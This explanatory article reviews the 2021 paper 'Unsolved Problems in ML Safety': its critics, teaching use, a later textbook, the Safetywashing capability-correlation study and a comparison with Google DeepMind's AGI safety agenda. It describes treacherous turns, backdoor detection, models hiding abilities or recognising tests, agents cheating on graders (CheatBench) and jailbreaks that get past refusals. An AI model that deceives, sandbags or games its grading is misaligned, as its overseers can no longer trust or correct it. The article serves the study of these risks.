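The engineer also had trouble matching the risk equation to the four areas. In the equation, exposure means contact with a hazard, but monitoring seemed to expose hazards in the sense of revealing hidden ones. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could recognise situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. That would reduce contact with the hazard, but only if someone or something acted on the warning.

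Many of the techniques were for image classifiers, and the engineer doubted they would carry over to much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed that tricks such as rotating images would not align a future AGI, but thought they could help show what general robustness requires. He disagreed that adversarial robustness improves capabilities, because robust models tend to be less accurate.

The most serious complaint was about threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how a danger could arise. The engineer wanted to know how current ML could lead to an existential catastrophe and how each technique would help prevent it. The chapter on existential risk instead relied on general arguments and the opinions of famous people. Weaponised AI was the most concrete example, and the engineer found it harder to see how deceptive or persuasive AI would lead to catastrophe.

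Woodside answered that the chapter was unfinished. A commenter defended the limited treatment, saying that the course also served people interested only in the technical content, and that a fuller treatment might make them think they had to accept the arguments before working on the problems. The engineer replied that removing the chapter might be better than including the arguments without engaging with them properly.

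CAIS kept the chapter and added to it. The later syllabus assigns *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use stories to illustrate how malicious use, competition, careless organisations and rogue AI could each lead to disaster. These stories partly meet the request for threat models, but they do not by themselves show that a particular technique would prevent a catastrophe.

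### The workshop and use in universities

The four areas were also the topics of a workshop at NeurIPS in 2022, which the ML Safety Newsletter announced. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. The paper had left that subject in the background, but about a year later Hendrycks was promoting the workshop. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for good explanations of how a paper's research related to existential risk.

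NeurIPS lists an afternoon poster session for the workshop, so it took place. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported that NeurIPS had accepted 63 of 106 proposals, so acceptance was only a modest sign of approval. The prizes also make it hard to tell how many researchers would have discussed existential risk without being paid.

Two cases from 2023 suggest that people outside CAIS adopted the framework. *Machine Learning Safety*, a lecture at the South Korean university KAIST, cites the course's website and presents robustness, monitoring and alignment as the key research areas in AI safety, but leaves out systemic safety. In Sweden, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology used all four areas to define ML safety in an application for computing time, recorded by NAISS, the national supercomputing organisation. He placed his own project,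 a benchmark for anomaly detection, under monitoring. Hendrycks wanted the framework to be used in this way, but two cases cannot show how common such use was.

### The textbook

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is for a wider audience and does not require any previous study of AI. It has eight chapters:

1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks
2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals
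3. Single-Agent Safety
4. Safety Engineering
5. Complex Systems
6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics
7. Collective Action Problems
8. Governance

The paper's four areas are sections of the third chapter and take up about 50 of the book's nearly 500 pages. Hendrycks gives systemic safety only about two pages there, although the later chapters on collective action and governance cover many related dangers. Safety engineering has a whole chapter. The book begins with catastrophic risk, which the course left until its last unit.

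Some problems changed areas again. Proxy gaming is now under robustness, after appearing under alignment in the paper and monitoring in the course. Trojans have moved from monitoring to robustness. These moves support the Refine engineer's criticism that the boundaries between the areas are fuzzy. The heading doesn't affect how a method for detecting proxy gaming works, but a newcomer who learns the areas as firm divisions of the field could be confused by the next syllabus.

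### What CAIS teaches in 2026

CAIS now also offers a free online course on Coursera that shortens and updates the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governance. It is not organised around the four areas. The older Intro to ML Safety was still online in March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of its site. The site invited people to express interest in the next semester, but it is unclear whether CAIS has taught the course since 2023.

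The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has also recently recruited well beyond ML. From June to August 2026, it ran a funded fellowship in San Francisco for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related subjects. The fellowship required no previous research on AI. CAIS credits a similar fellowship for philosophers in 2023 with more than 25 papers.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still does technical work. Its *AI Safety Research* page divides its publications into conceptual and technical research, and lists the 2021 paper under conceptual research as a roadmap for ML safety. Robustness is the only one of the paper's four areas that is also a label for individual papers. The latest paper labelled "anomaly detection" dates from 2019, even though that problem tied for first in the 2021 ratings.

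Researchers still study proxy gaming. In September 2026 CAIS released CheatBench, which gives AI agents difficult assignments along with opportunities to cheat, such as finding hidden answers or manipulating the grading. It measures how often they cheat in ten kinds of work, including mathematics and coding.

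## Disputes over what the list includes and leaves out

### Whether the list misses the central danger

Many people who study existential risk worry most about a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people can correct it and turns on them once they no longer can. The most closely related problem on the 2021 list is the search for backdoors, and critics doubt that it is close enough. Hendrycks and Woodside recorded this objection among many others in their fifth "Pragmatic AI Safety" post, but did not say who held the objections and did not endorse them all.

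An experimenter who plants a backdoor usually trains a classifier to give a wrong label when a trigger appears. A system that had learned to deceive people might hide far more complicated behavior, and no person would have chosen how to hide it. A detector that finds every planted backdoor could still miss that behavior. Other critics thought the research might be unnecessary, because a system would struggle to keep up a large deception or would reveal its intentions in its train of thought.

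In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks had called backdoors only a "potentially useful related problem". Researchers who plant a backdoor know what a detector should find, which they wouldn't know if deception arose by itself. A detector that misses planted behaviour is clearly inadequate, though one that finds it may still miss deception that nobody planted. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind still saw a use for such exercises in 2025. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes tests in which one team modifies a model and another tries to detect the modification.

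Critics also object that anomaly detectors may warn too late. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted detectors to find rogue systems while the harm was still small, and to act as tripwires around systems that nobody yet considered safe. This works only if dangerous systems fail in small ways first. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that AI abilities will not jump far without a large increase in computing power or research effort. Anyone who expects a sudden jump, or a system that delays harmful behavior, has less reason to rely on detection.

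Honesty has a similar weakness. If developers select for models that are both powerful and honest, they may get models that tend to seek power without knowing it. Such a model could answer every question about its plans sincerely and still be dangerous.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) has no heading for interpretability or scalable oversight, two topics that bear directly on deception. Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model works inside. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems whose work people cannot judge unaided, for instance by having AI systems criticise each other's answers. The paper includes a brief suggestion of this kind under proxy gaming.

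Hendrycks deliberately left out a general call for interpretability. He told the Alignment Newsletter's readers that he preferred narrower problems that were more tractable and more neglected, such as making models honest and detecting unexpected abilities. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside did include the subject, under the heading "transparency". They rated it three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability, because it already had a large community and had failed to meet its own goals, such as finding behaviour that someone else had planted in a model. They also recorded the complaint that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field without solid results. On this view, people who want to detect deception should work on that directly. The argument for the broader field is that properly understanding a model would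 let people predict its behaviour in untested situations, including ones where they had not thought to look for deception.

### Whether existential risk takes up too much room

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the opposite complaint in *AI Safety for Everyone*, arguing that people increasingly treat AI safety as a project for preventing existential catastrophe. They say this may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt forecasts of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

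Their evidence is the review of peer-reviewed papers that Tech Policy Press summarised. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or ML with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, one of which was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through the citations, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and the papers on existential risk were only part of that group.

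The breadth of these results depends partly on the search. A search for "robust" will find many papers on statistical methods that tolerate bad data, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also acknowledge that they missed most preprints and all the discussion on internet forums, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Their review shows that a wide range of published work can reasonably count as safety research. It does not measure how much of the whole field's effort goes to existential risk or test whether the narrower definition drives anyone away.

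Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used the 2021 paper as a starting point for their review of the field, so it had a documented influence on which papers they covered, though they do not report how many of the 117 they found through it. They group it with literature on "emerging or hypothetical issues", next to a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. They also cite CAIS's public statement on AI risk as an example of the association they object to. Yet most of the list is the kind of work they want the field to recognise, and Hendrycks and colleagues had offered it to people with any motive. Adding more about treacherous turns would have answered the first group of critics but given Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh more to object to.

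### Telling safety progress from general progress

Safety research can make AI more capable in general, and for someone who fears very capable AI, this capabilities externality may cancel the safety benefit. For example, a model becomes more truthful if it stops saying things it believes to be false, expresses suitable uncertainty, or knows more, but only the first two are distinct safety goals. Training a model to satisfy people's preferences raises the same problem, because people prefer cleverer answers.

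Hendrycks and Woodside asked two questions about each problem: how far general progress in AI would help solve it, and how far work on it would add to that progress. They thought adversarial robustness was safe to work on. Anomaly detection also looked safe, because most researchers took a finished model and tried to get better warnings from it. They were less sure about forecasting, and thought researchers should stop if work on it began to advance general abilities.

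These were mostly judgements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgements with measurements. Hendrycks, a co-author, contributed the idea. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

They first collected the scores of many language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

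(*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models, this single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. Finally, they compared each model's capability score with its score on a safety test, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. With *n* models and no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, then Σ*d*² = 4 and *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety test with a similar figure may be measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low.

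The table matches some of their results to the nearest problem on the 2021 list. A higher safety score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

| Nearest problem on the list | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A: natural photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI: text questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
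| Adversarial robustness | PGD: small computed changes to images | −41.8% |
| Adversarial robustness | GCG: computed text that gets past a model's refusals | −28.4% |
| Representative outputs | TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Representative outputs | Brier score on language questions | 95.5% |
| Representative outputs | Calibration error on language questions | 20.1% |
| Value learning | ETHICS: recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
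| Translating values into action | MACHIAVELLI: behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Hidden model functionality | WMDP: lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The choice of test often matters more than the choice of problem, as the two measures of calibration show. One of them, the Brier score, is the sum of calibration error and the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score on a supposed measure of calibration.

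Results on TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, are less favorable to the list. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that larger language models produced more misconceptions. By 2024, more capable models did better on the test, so a problem that had seemed likely to worsen with scale was improving. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, increased with capability, as expected, because a model that knows more biology generally also knows more dangerous biology.

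*Safetywashing* also replies to people who wanted more on scalable oversight. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets used in oversight experiments, had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 percent with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of scalable oversight research amounts to making models better at answering questions. The figures support this only weakly, because they show how well models answer hard questions alone, whereas an oversight experiment tests whether a less knowledgeable judge can work out which answers to trust.

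More generally, a high correlation suggests that general progress will improve a safety score, but it does not show that work on the safety problem will speed up general progress, which is the worry about externalities. For example, recalibrating a finished model can improve its Brier score without making it more accurate. The sample is also small. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of 20 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −20 to 55 percent. Ren and colleagues also did not cover anomaly detection, trojans or transparency, which lacked well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks and Woodside had some earlier evidence on anomaly detection. The trend among image models implied that even perfect accuracy would bring a standard detection score to only about 88 percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

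Shah and colleagues have since counted some general progress as a safety measure. They list better capabilities among the ways to prevent AI mistakes and expect monitoring to improve as models do. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' findings, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents while being more useful to a criminal. The dispute is mainly about whether safety researchers should spend their time on improvements that developers will pursue anyway. Ren and colleagues asked designers of new safety tests to report how closely the results correlate with capability, but it is unclear how many have done so.

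### How the chosen problems have fared

Adversarial robustness had the lowest total rating in 2021, but it has become part of the defence against misuse. Shah and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, and to make sure that the refusals withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get past them. Jailbreaks can use any wording, so resisting them is much closer to the broad problem that Hendrycks and colleagues recommended than to the problem of resisting tiny changes to pixels. It is less clear that the earlier work on images helped. Hendrycks and Woodside noted in 2022 that little knowledge seemed to pass between image and text research.

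Laboratories now test models for hazardous capabilities to help decide what safeguards they need. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind requires no special protection against misuse for a model that cannot cause severe harm, but if a model can, people must test its safeguards by trying to break them. The 2021 proposal for a testbed anticipated this approach, though DeepMind may not have got the idea there. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested making models forget dangerous abilities, but this has gone less well, and Shah and colleagues call it technically elusive.

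The 2021 worry about systems that behave differently under observation also looks less speculative now. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which models hid their abilities when they had an incentive to, and a 2025 finding by the research group Apollo that models sometimes show they know they are being evaluated. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but recognising the test makes its good behaviour there less informative.

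Events have followed the paper most closely in cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a leading model could make hacking much easier. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were given access so that they could secure their own software.

In their list, however, Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for clearly defensive techniques. Hendrycks and Woodside later gave intruder detectors as a suitable example and automated hacking tools as an unsuitable one. Anthropic instead gave defenders early access to a model that was also good at carrying out attacks. If the most useful defensive tools come from general progress in AI, researchers have fewer opportunities to build defences that attackers cannot use.

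It is unclear whether Hendrycks was right to avoid a broad call for interpretability. Shah and colleagues ask for significant investment in the basic science of interpretability, which they hope could expose misaligned models that pass their developers' tests. But in 2025 they also wrote that the research was "still quite nascent" and had not yet made this possible. Their assessment fits the single dot that Hendrycks and Woodside had given interpretability for tractability, although Shah and colleagues evidently thought the possible benefits justified the effort.

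Hendrycks changed his mind about some of the listed problems within a year. His 2022 post with Woodside does not treat proxy gaming as a separate area because they saw it as robustness and monitoring applied to agents. They also put research on agents that prefer reversible actions on a list of possible future areas, because the available methods for keeping options open might encourage a system to seek power. Proxy gaming has since returned to prominence, and CAIS now measures it with CheatBench.

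### The list beside Google DeepMind's agenda

Shah and colleagues describe one company's plan to prevent severe harm from AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for anyone in ML looking for a research topic. The two documents cover many of the same techniques but divide the subject differently.

| Subject | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events and honest mistakes | A main problem under robustness | Out of scope |
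| Deliberate misuse | Spread across several problems | One of two main subjects |
| Systems that knowingly act against their developers | Discussed under monitoring and alignment | One of two main subjects |
| Supervising systems more capable than people | A suggestion under proxy gaming | Its own section |
| Interpretability | Split into narrower problems | Its own section |
| Security | ML that protects software and networks | Protecting models from theft, and limiting what a model can do |
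| Decisions by governments and other institutions | A problem under systemic safety | Mostly out of scope |

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues thought that existing software methods would not carry over to ML. They differ partly because Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which excludes a crash caused by a self-driving car misreading an unusual stop sign.

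Someone who read only the 2021 paper would think of safety research as a collection of open problems in ML, many of which a student could start on using an image classifier. They would also learn that the field deals with careless institutions and unsettled moral questions as well as faulty models. The field would look more urgent and more specialised to someone who read only Shah and colleagues. That reader would learn that AI as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks might plausibly exist by 2030, and that developers should treat such a system much as a company treats an employee it does not trust. Research would seem to lead towards a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe.

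Shah and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, but that is weak evidence that it shaped their agenda. They describe Anthropic's 2023 account of its safety views as the work most similar to theirs, and they credit computer security for much of their thinking about how to contain a misaligned model.
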